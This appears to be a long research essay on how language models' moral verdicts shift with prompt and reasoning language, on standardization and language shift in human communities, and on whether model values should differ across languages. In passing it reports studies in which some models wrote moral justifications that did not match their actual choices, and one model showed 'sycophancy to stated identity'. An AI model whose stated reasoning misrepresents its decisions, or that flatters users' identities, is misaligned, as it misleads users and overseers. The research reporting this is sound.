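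Tam and colleagues set the reasoning language more gently, by supplying the first word or two, such as "Okay" or "Primero", and letting the model continue. They measured how often models complied with toxic requests. Reasoning in English instead of the user's language changed the average compliance rate by one point or less in six of seven languages, and by 4.6 points in Russian. Refusing a toxic request is a different task from judging a family quarrel, but these small differences are a reason not to expect effects as large as Touchent's everywhere.

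### Translations and hidden reasoning

Machine translation is a limited threat to the main finding. The reasoning-language effect compares verdicts on the same text, so translation errors would mostly inflate the prompt-language effect. Some translations changed details. The translating model was instructed to adapt the stories culturally, and in one story it replaced YouTube clips with videos on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform.

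Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment with Google Translate and eight of the models, and found average effects of 7.8 points for the reasoning language and 3.4 for the prompt language. The difference between the two came mainly from Ernie, DeepSeek and Nemotron. In four other models the effects were roughly equal, and in Claude the prompt language mattered slightly more.

The experiment also controls only what a model writes, and a model that writes Chinese may still rely on English-like internal representations. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some models wrote sophisticated moral justifications that did not match their choices.

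To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, Li and colleagues compared 13,017 pairs of outputs that differed only in the required reasoning language. The verdict changed in 19.3% of all pairs, but in only 2.9% of those with the most similar reasoning and explanations. The 2.9% figure probably overstates the influence of the reasoning, because the model writes its explanation after the verdict, so similar explanations are partly a result of identical verdicts. Among the quarter of pairs with the most similar reasoning, regardless of explanation, the verdict still changed in 14.5%. The written reasoning therefore seems to explain some of the effect, but leaves much of it unexplained. The length of the reasoning may also matter, since the Chinese reasoning had only about a quarter as many characters. However, each Chinese character carries more meaning, so this doesn't show that the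 models deliberated less.

### The foreign-language effect in people

People can also judge differently in another language. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) asked 725 students whether they would push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a train from killing five others. In their native language, 18% said yes, compared with 44% in a foreign language. About 80% in either language were willing to save the five by pulling a switch, which also kills one person but feels less violent.

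The effect depended on whether the language was foreign rather than on the culture associated with it. Native Spanish speakers chose to push more often in English (47%) than in Spanish (19%), while native English speakers chose to push more often in Spanish (40%) than in English (18%).

The parallel Li and colleagues suggest with their models is weak. Models have no obvious native language, and the direction of their shift does not depend on which language is probably dominant. Ernie, which kept reasoning in Chinese when told to use English, was more lenient in Chinese. So was Magistral, from the French company Mistral. If using a foreign language caused the shift, Chinese should not have had the same effect on both.

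The judgments differ as well, since one is a willingness to sacrifice one person for five and the other is finding fewer people at fault in family quarrels. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 97 results from 19 papers and found a small overall effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was somewhat larger for dilemmas like the footbridge, but the paper found no reliable effect on judgments of everyday conduct, which are closest to the Reddit dilemmas.

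Even the effect on sacrificial dilemmas does not always appear. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) reports two preregistered studies that found no difference in people's decisions, although in the first study people using a foreign language were less confident and changed their minds more often. *Meanness trumps language* (Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues, 2023) found no effect in 52 students who had spoken both Catalan and Spanish from an early age. A model that learns many languages in the same pretraining run is arguably more like these students than like someone who started learning a second language as a teenager.

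Costa and colleagues attribute the effect to weaker emotional reactions in a foreign language, an explanation that is hard to apply to a model. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that weaker emotions did not account for the effect and proposed that people have less access to social and moral norms in a foreign language, which is easier to apply to a model. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*, report that models recall facts about a culture more accurately when they reason in a language associated with it. They trained models to choose their reasoning language for each question, which raised scores on two tests of cultural knowledge, though by only 0.7 points for the largest model.

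### Making a model reason in the user's language

If models recall local norms better in the local language, it might help to make them reason in it. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tried this in *MET* with Qwen3-4B in English, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. Their test describes a high-stakes situation and a character with particular values, then asks whether an action is acceptable from that character's perspective. The answer can be yes, no or ambiguous. Native speakers checked that the situations suited each culture. For example, a story about Amazon might instead involve the Korean company Naver.

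When the researchers again supplied the first words to force the model to reason in the user's language, its average score fell by 2.17 points out of 100. They conclude that the untrained model could not reason well enough in most of these languages.

The researchers then had the model select relevant considerations from a list of 37, drawn from philosophy and psychology, and reason from them in the user's language. They kept only the reasoning that led to a correct answer, balanced it across the six languages and trained the model on it. Reasoning in the user's language rose by an average of 62 percentage points. When required to reason in that language, the trained model scored 2.02 points higher than the original model had when free to reason in any language. In Hindi, however, the original model did best when free to choose.

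Training therefore removed the average disadvantage of native-language reasoning, but this doesn't show that reasoning in the user's language improves moral judgment. The training also taught the model to weigh more considerations, and the comparison did not include a model given the same training in English. The correct answers depend on the character's stated values, so a higher score in Hindi means the model followed a description better, not that its own default judgments moved closer to those of Hindi speakers.

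Training a model to reason in a language other than English can also make its moral judgments worse, even by the standards of that language's speakers. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) trained a model to reason entirely in Japanese, mostly on mathematics, coding and science. Its score on a test of everyday Japanese morality fell from 88.3% to 86.7%, and its score on an American, Canadian and British test translated into Japanese fell from 75.9% to 72.2%. Because both scores fell, Jinnai suspects that the training weakened the model's social judgment in general, since it contained little about social life.

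## What standardization and language shift show about languages and norms

Jinnai's results suggest that a model can use more of a language without gaining a better grasp of its speakers' norms. People's language and norms can also change separately, and linguists have studied two processes in which this happens. In standardization, one variety of a language becomes the standard for everyone who writes it. In language shift, a community gives up one language for another, usually over generations. These processes suggest how writing with AI might affect people, and researchers have begun to test some of those possibilities.

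### How a dialect becomes a standard

The best-known account of standardization comes from the linguist Einar Haugen (1966), in *Dialect, Language, Nation*. He describes four steps, which can overlap:

1. *Selection*: a society chooses the variety on which to base the standard, often that of an elite or a capital city.
2. *Codification*: grammars, dictionaries and spelling rules fix its form. The ideal is "minimal variation in form", with one spelling for each word.
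3. *Elaboration*: people extend it to new uses, such as law, science and government. The ideal is "maximal variation in function".
4. *Acceptance*: enough people learn and use it, usually because it brings them status, work or membership of a nation.

Haugen writes that selecting a variety as the standard gives its speakers prestige and "a headstart in the race for power and position". Italy based its standard on the speech of Tuscany, so Piedmontese came to count as a mere dialect, although it differs from both Italian and French and has a long written tradition. Reformers have sometimes tried to avoid favouring anyone by building a standard from several dialects. They can reconstruct a common ancestor, go back to older writings or combine the most widely used forms, but these methods often give conflicting results.

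Shared spellings and meanings reduce misunderstanding. Standard language ideology is the further belief that the standard is the correct form of the language and that other varieties are defective. In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) applies two classic accounts of this belief to AI. James and Lesley Milroy argue that political, economic and ideological forces drive standardization, and that it is not a natural stage in a language's evolution. Rosina Lippi-Green calls the standard language a "myth" and describes the ideology as a bias towards an "abstracted, idealized, and homogeneous spoken language".

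Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* that no community speaks the standard exactly, and that other varieties have consistent grammars of their own. People nevertheless dismiss African American English as broken English, and researchers have linked speaking it to being refused housing.

### How language models could repeat the four steps

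Language models depend on earlier standardization. *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026) describes the linguist Britta Schneider's argument that schools and mass literacy produced the large amounts of uniform text from which a program can learn to predict words. Much of the selection among forms of a language therefore took place before anyone built a model.

Many developers then remove web pages that contain words on a blocklist, and Smith and colleagues report that such filters disproportionately delete non-standard English. The result resembles a standard built from the most widely used forms, except that a form's weight in training depends on how much text uses it, not on how many people do. In the Italian province of South Tyrol, for example, about 300,000 people use German dialects every day, including in informal writing, but those dialects are largely absent from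 training data.

Tokenization is similar to codification, because it splits all text into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed list. The list reflects how often each piece occurs in a large body of text, so common standard spellings need fewer tokens. In BERT, an older but widely used model, the English word "tokenization" takes two tokens and its Irish equivalent takes five. Text in dialects that people spell in several ways is especially likely to break into small fragments. Providers often charge by the token, so speakers of these dialects pay more, and models also tend to perform worse on fragmented text.

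Preference tuning can further narrow the range of accepted forms if raters have to reward "correct" language. Ugwuanyi cites a study of annotators in India, Kenya, Nigeria and other countries who felt constrained by strict quality rules based on Western norms. Automatic correction affects users more directly than a chatbot that replies in standard English, because it underlines their own sentences as mistakes, while the chatbot only provides an example of the norm.

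Language models could favor the elaboration of standard varieties or help extend languages that now have fewer uses. If developers test models mainly in standard varieties, the models will probably improve most at writing contracts or lessons in those varieties, giving people another reason to use those varieties. Ugwuanyi reports that two widely used benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, cover a narrow subset of American English. But a model that could write a good chemistry lesson in a language with few textbooks would extend that language to a new use, much as Finland extended the uses of Finnish in the 19th century.

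Acceptance depends on the users. Smith and colleagues cite research in which speakers of African American English preferred chatbots that used mainstream English to ones that used their own variety. They may have thought mainstream English suited a chatbot better, or they may have disliked a clumsy imitation, since models have trouble writing natural African American English.

The clearest evidence that language models default to standard English comes from an evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ten varieties of English. The models' replies dropped more than 84% of the features of each of eight non-standard varieties, and more than 96% for Scottish, Jamaican, Singaporean and African American English. Native speakers also found the replies to non-standard varieties more demeaning than those to standard ones, by 22% according to Smith and colleagues and 25% according to Ugwuanyi. A Scottish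 user may want a reply in standard English, so using it is not in itself a fault, but a demeaning reply is harder to defend. The evaluation covered only the models' writing, so it does not show whether users' own writing changes.

### AI help and the variety of people's writing

AI help can improve each person's text while making everyone's texts more alike. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) calls this loss of variety across users "homogenization". *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) says that controlled studies partly support the claim that it happens. In one, Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays were less diverse when people wrote them with an instruction-tuned model. In another, Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another.

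Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had three models polish texts that people wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The meaning mostly stayed the same, but the variance in the complexity of the writing fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the texts and the model. They also tracked 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts over several years. Variance declined in all three after ChatGPT's release. The share of AI-written text predicted the changes in the stories and abstracts, but not in the news. The abstracts had already been growing more alike before ChatGPT.

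These trends combine texts that people wrote alone, texts they edited with AI and texts that AI wrote entirely, so they do not show that anyone's unaided writing changed.

*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) looked for similar effects outside English. Juzek gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its continuations with the real second halves. The model overused words with similar meanings in many unrelated languages. It overused verbs such as "emphasize" in 24 languages, nouns such as "importance" in 20 and adjectives such as "innovative" in 18. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones.

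Juzek then compared how often the 20 most overused words in each language appeared in news from 2020–2021 and from 2023–2024. Their frequency rose in 26 of the 34 languages, and by 15.1% on average, while that of comparison words fell by 4.5%. It rose by 70.8% in German, but fell by 33.2% in Persian and 29.9% in Japanese. The mix of news sites also changed over time, so AI is not the only possible cause.

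The model's word preferences suggest that it writes in a similar style in many languages, as the first view predicts. However, a preference for the word "emphasize" is not a moral position. The style also depends on the developer, since GPT's and Gemini's word preferences in English correlated at only 0.46.

### Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether AI help makes people from different cultures write more alike. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o suggested continuations of up to ten words to 65 participants chosen at random.

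The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, then compared texts on the same topic. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, where 1 is the maximum. A simple classifier identified the writer's country correctly 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the leave requests alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time.

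One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, who had AI suggestions, wrote more generally about lights, sweets, new clothes and family gatherings. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. Most participants ignored these, and the share of Indians who chose Christmas was 12.5% without suggestions and 13.9% with them. The suggestions seem to have changed how people described a festival more than which one they chose.

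Agarwal and colleagues conclude that AI moved Indian writers towards Western styles. They tested this by comparing Indian and American texts when only one group had used AI. With AI, Indians' writing became more similar to that of unaided Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' writing became more similar to that of unaided Indians by 0.12. The larger shift among Indians fits their conclusion, but both effects are small. Writing also became more alike within each country, so some of the convergence may be towards GPT-4o's own style rather than American norms. The statistical tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although they come from only 118 people, so the results are less certain than they look.

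### Japanese emails with American manners

If convergence comes from the tool's style, a tool that writes in a Japanese style should change how Americans write too. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 Japanese and 89 American employees, who wrote to a supervisor in their own languages. Each participant wrote one email alone and two with AI drafts, which they could edit freely. One draft was direct, and the other was full of apologies and polite hedges. The researchers counted such markers of indirectness per 100 words.

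In the unaided emails, Japanese participants used significantly more of these markers than Americans. Compared with their unaided emails, Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer per 100 words with the direct draft, and Americans used 4.9 more with the indirect draft. A draft in the participants' usual style changed the rate by only 0.2 for the Japanese and 0.5 for the Americans.

The important finding from Sakai and colleagues is that people kept most of a draft that did not suit them, even in an email to a superior. On average, between 87% and 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. They emphasize that drafts have more influence when they conflict with a writer's own norms. But that follows almost automatically when people keep so much of the draft, because a draft far from someone's usual style will change the email more.

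The experiment probably exaggerates what Japanese users would experience. The researchers chose the pairs of drafts that contrasted most, and all three models they used to write drafts were more indirect when prompted in Japanese. Someone who asks for help in Japanese may therefore get a draft closer to Japanese norms than the direct one in the experiment.

### Why Oberwart's children learned German

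*Language Shift* (1995) quotes Uriel Weinreich's definition of language shift, "the change from the habitual use of one language to that of another", and says the change typically includes a period of bilingualism. The sociolinguist Joshua Fishman studied bilingual communities by domain, a setting such as home, work, school or worship in which people habitually use a particular language. People may switch to one language at work and school but keep the other at home. Fishman considered the home decisive, because a language that parents no longer speak to their children soon has no new native speakers.

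Gal (1978), in *Peasant Men Can't Get Wives*, shows how the values people attach to each language can determine which one survives. In 1974 she studied Oberwart, a town in eastern Austria that had belonged to Hungary until 1921. About a quarter of its residents belonged to a traditionally peasant community that spoke both Hungarian and German. By 1972 only about a third of them lived by farming alone. Hungarian had come to stand for peasant life, and German for paid work, money and prestige.

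Gal asked 32 bilingual residents which language they used with eleven kinds of listener, from God and grandparents to government officials and doctors, and compared the answers with what she observed. A 64-year-old woman used Hungarian with all eleven. A 14-year-old girl, to whom only seven kinds applied, used only Hungarian with one, both languages with another and only German with the other five. German spread from one kind of listener to the next in nearly the same order for everyone, usually with a stage in which people used both languages.

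Among men of all ages and middle-aged women, those who spent more time with peasants used more Hungarian. Young women used mostly German, even if most of the people they knew were peasants. Gal attributes the young women's use of German to the life a peasant's wife could expect. Farm households bought machines for the men's work first, and a young wife often lived under her mother-in-law's authority. A worker's wife had less work and more access to money. The marriage records support this explanation.

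| Period | Bilingual residents who married within the community | Bilingual peasant men who married within the community |
|---|---|---|
| 1911–1940 | 71% | 87% |
| 1941–1960 | 65% | 54% |
| 1961–1972 | 32% | 0% |

The peasant men who married in the last period found wives in nearby villages where people spoke only German. The children of these marriages rarely learned Hungarian. The young women's rejection of farm life therefore reduced the use of Hungarian in two ways. The women spoke less of it themselves, and the men most likely to speak it had children who grew up with German.

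Gal chose the 32 people to cover a range of ages and social circles, not to represent the community, and she does not say how many marriages the 0% is based on. But what young women said about farm life, how they spoke and whom they married all support the same conclusion.

### The same language with different norms

Young workers in Oberwart often said, in Hungarian, that only old peasants speak Hungarian, using the language of peasant life to reject that life. The first lesson for language models is that a language can survive while the norms people express in it change. The Japanese email experiment gives a small example, in which participants wrote in Japanese throughout but with less of the usual deference.

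A community can also adopt a dominant language and use it to express its own norms. In the 1980s, the linguist Braj Kachru divided the countries where people use English into three circles. The Inner Circle includes Britain and the United States. The Outer Circle includes India and Nigeria, where English arrived with colonial rule and remained in government and schools. In the Expanding Circle, which includes China, people learn English mainly as a foreign language. Kachru argued that people in the Outer Circle had developed Englishes with their own norms, and that judging these as faulty British English was a mistake.

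Agarwal and colleagues' experiment is a modest test of this idea. Indians who wrote in English without AI described religious rituals and regional recipes, and the classifier could usually tell even their leave requests from Americans'. The classifier may have relied on grammar or vocabulary as much as on norms, but using English had clearly not made these participants write like Americans.

AI can also affect how readers judge these Englishes. In April 2024, the American investor Paul Graham wrote that the word "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school. A *Guardian* article that month attributed the models' use of the word to African workers who had helped train them, since "delve" is more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English.

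Ugwuanyi checked this against a large collection of online news. The phrase "delve into" rose from at most 1.69 uses per million words between 2018 and 2022 to 4.68 in 2023. It was most common in Asian countries and territories such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India; Nigeria was not near the top. That ranking counts against a specifically Nigerian origin, although news is a different kind of writing from business correspondence. The dispute also shows that readers can mistake a person's ordinary English for a machine's.

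### Whose norms a standard represents

Second, a standard variety may represent only some of a language's speakers, in minority languages as well as in English. According to Smith and colleagues, people may see speakers of standard Quechua as more educated but less truly indigenous than speakers of local varieties. Kurdish has more than 40 million speakers in several countries. Platzgummer and colleagues report that developers have modest resources for Central and Northern Kurdish but almost none for Southern Kurdish, Hawrami or Zazaki. A model that officially supports Kurdish may therefore be of little use to many Kurds.

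A difference in dialect does not prove a difference in values. Speakers of Hawrami and Northern Kurdish, for example, may well agree about divorce. But the people who write most in a standard variety may have different values from its other speakers. In Oberwart, young women and old peasants spoke the same two languages but had very different opinions of farm life, so a model trained only on one group's letters would have misrepresented the other. Smith and colleagues warn that national AI projects could repeat the problem if they replace the dominance of English with that of one favoured domestic variety.

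### Where the comparison with models fails

Standardization has usually served a state. French revolutionaries, for example, passed a resolution condemning dialects as a remnant of feudal society. Platzgummer and colleagues, again following Schneider, note that AI companies mostly have commercial aims and no particular interest in making a nation speak alike. The companies may even profit from variety, because a model can easily adapt its style to each user, which a printed grammar cannot do. Platzgummer and colleagues therefore leave open whether models will reduce the variation within a language. If enough people write to chatbots in dialect, models might reinforce the dialects instead.

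Another difference is that states can enforce a standard language through schools, exams and public jobs, but no authority requires people to write like ChatGPT. Mastering a standard normally raises a writer's status, while the reaction to "delve" suggests that sounding like a chatbot can lower it.

The comparison with language shift is weaker. Women in Oberwart preferred German because of the life it stood for. A language model has no such reasons, and its mix of languages depends on the text and training its developers choose. Language shift is therefore more useful for thinking about the people who use models than for explaining the models' answers. Neither standardization nor language shift has a close equivalent to one system that writes in dozens of languages and can spread the same habits to all of them.

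### Observed and predicted effects on speakers

The experiments with Indian, American and Japanese writers found changes in the texts people wrote with AI help, but many of the larger claims are about lasting changes in the people themselves. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which models favour common phrases and ideas, users absorb them, and human expression becomes more uniform. Sakai and colleagues suggest that people who receive AI-drafted emails may gradually change their idea of what a normal email looks like.

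Beyond edited text, Juzek cites studies that found that words chatbots favour have become more common in unscripted spoken English since ChatGPT's release. These speakers are probably not reading from a draft, so they may have picked up the words from AI or from other people. However, some of these words were already becoming more common before 2022, and a change in vocabulary does not show that moral norms have changed.

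Language shift caused by AI is still a prediction. If AI tools gave much better medical advice or job training in English than in a family's own language, they would strengthen English in those domains, and some parents might start speaking English at home. Such a shift would take a generation to become clear, and ChatGPT is only four years old.

Researchers could test the prediction about emails much sooner by randomly assigning Japanese employees to work with or without direct AI drafts for a year, then asking both groups to write emails without help. If the group that had used the drafts wrote more directly than the other group, the drafts would have changed the writers' own habits as well as the emails they sent.

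## Whether a model's values should differ between languages, and what that would take

Even a developer that knew exactly how its model's answers change between languages would still have to decide which changes to keep. Anthropic faces this decision with Claude, which expresses more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian. Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, describes core values such as warmth, caution and honesty. Anthropic acknowledges that the constitution does not specify how these values should vary across languages, and that it does not yet know how much of the variation is desirable. To decide, Anthropic would need to understand and weigh the perspectives of the people who speak each language.

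### Equal commitments, community norms or a fixed core

The arguments for keeping a model's commitments the same in every language appeal to equal treatment, safety and the protection of dissidents and minorities. On this view, a developer owes a Swahili speaker as much honesty as an English speaker, and instructions for a weapon are as dangerous in Thai as in French. AI companies have adopted parts of this position. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for its models, includes "red-line principles" that put human safety and human rights first. According to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), these principles apply to every deployment, including versions adapted for governments, and rule out enabling persecution or mass surveillance. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) has a similar list of things Claude should never do, and treats the persecution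 of dissidents and journalists as an illegitimate use of power.

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) points out that a specific group of people writes a constitution, so a model that follows it may reflect their culture. Anthropic concedes that its approach is not fully neutral between ethical positions, but it aims for judgments that a wide range of people can be reasonably comfortable with.

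Supporters of national AI models often want a model to reflect its own community's norms. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, argues that a model needs to respect religious beliefs, understand local taboos and follow regional customs to keep the public's trust. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has argued that a country's own AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". *GYROval* describes governments' worry about relying on foreign norms for important local decisions. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) makes the more theoretical argument that individual preferences cannot settle what is appropriate between, say, a son and his father, because that also depends on expectations the two share with others.

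Communities disagree internally and change over time. *Buy versus Build an LLM* notes that younger people in some countries increasingly adopt global norms. In those countries, a model that promoted local tradition would favor one generation's values over another's.

One compromise is to keep core values the same across languages and let manners and answers to contested questions vary. OpenAI's approach to localization comes close to this. Localization may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". That rule covers facts and manners, but not value questions such as whether divorce is justifiable. Anthropic's constitution provides more guidance on such questions. It notes that what people consider appropriate on political and religious subjects may vary across regions and cultures, and by default the model should give balanced information and not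 volunteer political opinions.

### Feedback on a business plan

Suppose two founders submit the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and its sales forecast is unrealistic. If a model should have the same commitments in both languages, it should tell both founders about the problem. Anthropic's constitution strongly supports this, since it rules out white lies and false impressions created by selective emphasis. If a model should instead follow each community's norms, a gentler answer in Hindi might be justified, because Hindi speakers may expect encouragement and find bluntness rude. But Anthropic says it does not know what kinds of variation its users want, so Claude's extra warmth in Hindi is not evidence that it fits the community's norms better.

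Keeping the verdict fixed and varying only the manners can still change the message, because manners also carry information. Someone who knows the conventions may read a mild remark as serious criticism, while someone else takes it literally. The founders may therefore need different wording to form the same impression, so comparing their resulting views of the forecast is a better test than comparing the wording. Those views might differ in Anthropic's own example, because although the constitution allows any user to ask for harsh feedback without diplomatic softening, a founder who doesn't realize that the reply was softened has no reason to ask.

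### A question about a government

Suppose someone asks, in a language whose press the state censors, whether their government handled a flood well. Waight and colleagues found that models tend to be more favourable to those in power in such languages. Following community norms is risky here because people may hide what they think when criticism is dangerous, so the government would, in effect, help to set the norm used to judge it.

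To have the same commitments in every language, a model would need to use the same evidence and apply the same standard of criticism in each. For example, if independent investigators dispute a death toll, the model should describe it as disputed in every language. This doesn't mean translating the English answer, which may itself be slanted.

A fixed core leads to almost the same answer, but OpenAI's version also has to deal with local law. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, OpenAI promises to tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. A dissident would know that something was missing but still not get the facts. The promise also covers only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so it may not apply to a service that a ministry builds on its models.

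### A gay user who asks in Arabic

If a gay man asked in Arabic whether there was something wrong with him, a model that repeated the majority opinion in most Arab countries would say yes, because most people there condemn homosexuality. But he is an Arabic speaker too, and defining "the community's norms" as majority opinion excludes him.

A model with the same commitments in every language would not treat a gay man with contempt or help anyone expose him. Its practical advice could still differ by country. Coming out to family may be good advice in Amsterdam but dangerous in a country that punishes homosexuality, so the model needs local knowledge to treat a gay man there as well as it treats a Dutch user.

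This is the hardest case for a fixed core, because someone must decide whether "nothing is wrong with you" belongs to the core or to the contested questions. Many religious Arabic speakers would object to putting it in the core. They could point out that models in Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's study rated homosexuality as more justifiable than even the Dutch public did. A narrower core would avoid part of this dispute. It would forbid demeaning the user, endangering him or telling him falsely that he is ill, without committing the model to a particular rating of homosexuality on a survey scale.

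The constitution also allows Claude to explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the framework clear. Similarly, if someone asks what Islamic scholars teach about homosexuality, a model can describe their teaching without adopting it. But a summary of doctrine would not answer the man who asks whether something is wrong with him.

A narrow core of shared values, combined with local knowledge and manners, works better in these cases than either alternative, but it doesn't settle how a model should handle questions outside that core.

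### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model could serve people whose values differ:

- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, such as safety rules. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that a public considers acceptable.
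- *Steerable pluralism*: the model answers faithfully from a particular perspective, such as a culture, a philosophy or a value, when someone selects it.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Suppose 70% of a language's speakers believe grown children must support their parents, 20% believe it depends on the children's means, and 10% believe there is no such duty. If 100 people asked a model about this in that language, they would receive the following answers.

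| Kind of pluralism | What the 100 people receive |
|---|---|
| Overton | Everyone gets all three answers, with the reasons for each |
| Steerable | Each person gets an answer from the perspective they selected |
| Distributional | About 70 people get the first answer, 20 the second and 10 the third, whatever their own views |

Distributional pluralism is the most literal way to reflect a community's norms. It suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, one of the uses Sorensen and colleagues have in mind, but it works badly for advice because chance decides which answer a person receives. They also warn that the more common a harmful opinion was, the more often a model would repeat it. A model that matched public opinion perfectly would usually give the gay user a condemning answer.

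Preference tuning seems to make this kind of match worse. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to international survey questions with those of several publics, using a distance that is 0 when the answers have identical proportions. Tuning raised the distance between Google's Gemma 7B and Japanese respondents from 0.33 to 0.51, and between Gemma and American respondents from 0.36 to 0.52. The two publics were only 0.26 apart. The distance grew partly because tuned models concentrate on a few answers, while people's answers are more spread out, so the increase does not by itself mean that the model moved towards a third set of values.

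Overton pluralism avoids the lottery, but developers of a multilingual model must choose whose window to use. If each language has its own, an answer that accepts homosexuality might be missing in Arabic and an answer that condemns it might be missing in Dutch. If all languages share one window, both answers appear everywhere, and some users in both languages will find the range offensive. A shared window fits a fixed core better, because a government cannot then remove an opinion by suppressing it locally. A badly drawn window can also give a weak position the same standing as a strong one. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training a single small model to present several perspectives, so developers do not need a separate model for each.

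Steerable pluralism gives users the most control. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats cultural alignment and personalization as forms of it. A developer still has to decide which perspectives to allow, and using a label as broad as "Arab" or "Indian" risks stereotyping. The model also needs information about which perspective the user wants.

### Prompt language as a signal

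The prompt language is the one signal a developer always has, but it doesn't reliably show which perspective a user wants, because people write in a language for many reasons. A Kenyan may use English because it was the language of her school, and a Syrian in Berlin may use German because he is practising it. A gay user may write in Arabic because he speaks it, which doesn't show whether he wants the majority's opinion of him.

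Even a user's cultural background would be only a rough guide to their values. Yao and colleagues gave a standard questionnaire on ten basic values to more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with at least 150 from each. The average difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, almost as large as the 0.354 between cultures. Participants also described their own values differently from what they believed their community expected. A model meant to reflect a community's norms could therefore match either what its members endorse or what they think other members endorse.

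Priorities also change with the subject. When participants ranked the values that mattered in concrete situations, conformity outweighed self-direction in questions of law and rights (0.201 to 0.153), but self-direction was far ahead in personal life choices (0.361 to 0.115). A participant's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would put first in a given situation only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true connection may be somewhat stronger, because a language model converted participants' answers about the situations into the questionnaire's ten values, and its errors would weaken the measured connection. Still, a developer who assigned one value profile to each language would often get the priorities wrong.

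Models also differ in what they take a language to signal. Besides the opposite shifts in Claude and Gemini, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* reports that another model adapted its answers to the user's stated country and largely ignored the language, which the paper calls "sycophancy to stated identity".

When a user writes in Arabic, a model has good reason to reply in Arabic, follow Arabic conventions of politeness and consider the laws of Arabic-speaking countries. On contested questions, it could present the range of answers or ask what the user wants. But asking puts a gay user in a hostile country at risk if he has to identify himself as gay to get a useful answer.

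### Local questions and several groups of raters

A developer who wants a model to serve a language community better needs more than additional text in that language. Models trained only on Arabic have still favoured Western names and foods. The text would have to come from people who live in the community and write for one another, and so would the questions used to train the model. In Yao and colleagues' study, participants could choose which situations revealed their culture's values. Singaporeans chose religion and politics about two percentage points more often than the four-country average, and Chinese participants chose family 1.3 points more often. Those differences are small, but people from different countries also chose different situations within the same topic. A developer who translates English questions chooses in advance which disagreements the model will learn about.

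The raters should come from several groups within the community, and the developer has to decide how to combine their ratings. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for this:

overall score = (average of *u*^(1−α))^(1 ÷ (1−α))

Here *u* is each group's rating, and α sets how much weight the least satisfied group receives. At α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as α grows, the result approaches the lowest rating. Suppose three groups of Arabic speakers rate two answers from 1 to 5.

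| | Ratings by the three groups | α = 0 (average) | α = 2 | Very large α (lowest rating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5, 5, 1 | 3.67 | 2.14 | 1 |
| Answer B | 4, 3, 3 | 3.33 | 3.27 | 3 |

The average favours answer A, which one group finds unacceptable, while α = 2 favours answer B. Choosing α therefore means deciding how much a majority can impose on a minority, and a developer that averages ratings makes that decision too. The formula also assumes that a rating of 3 means the same to every group, which may not be true.

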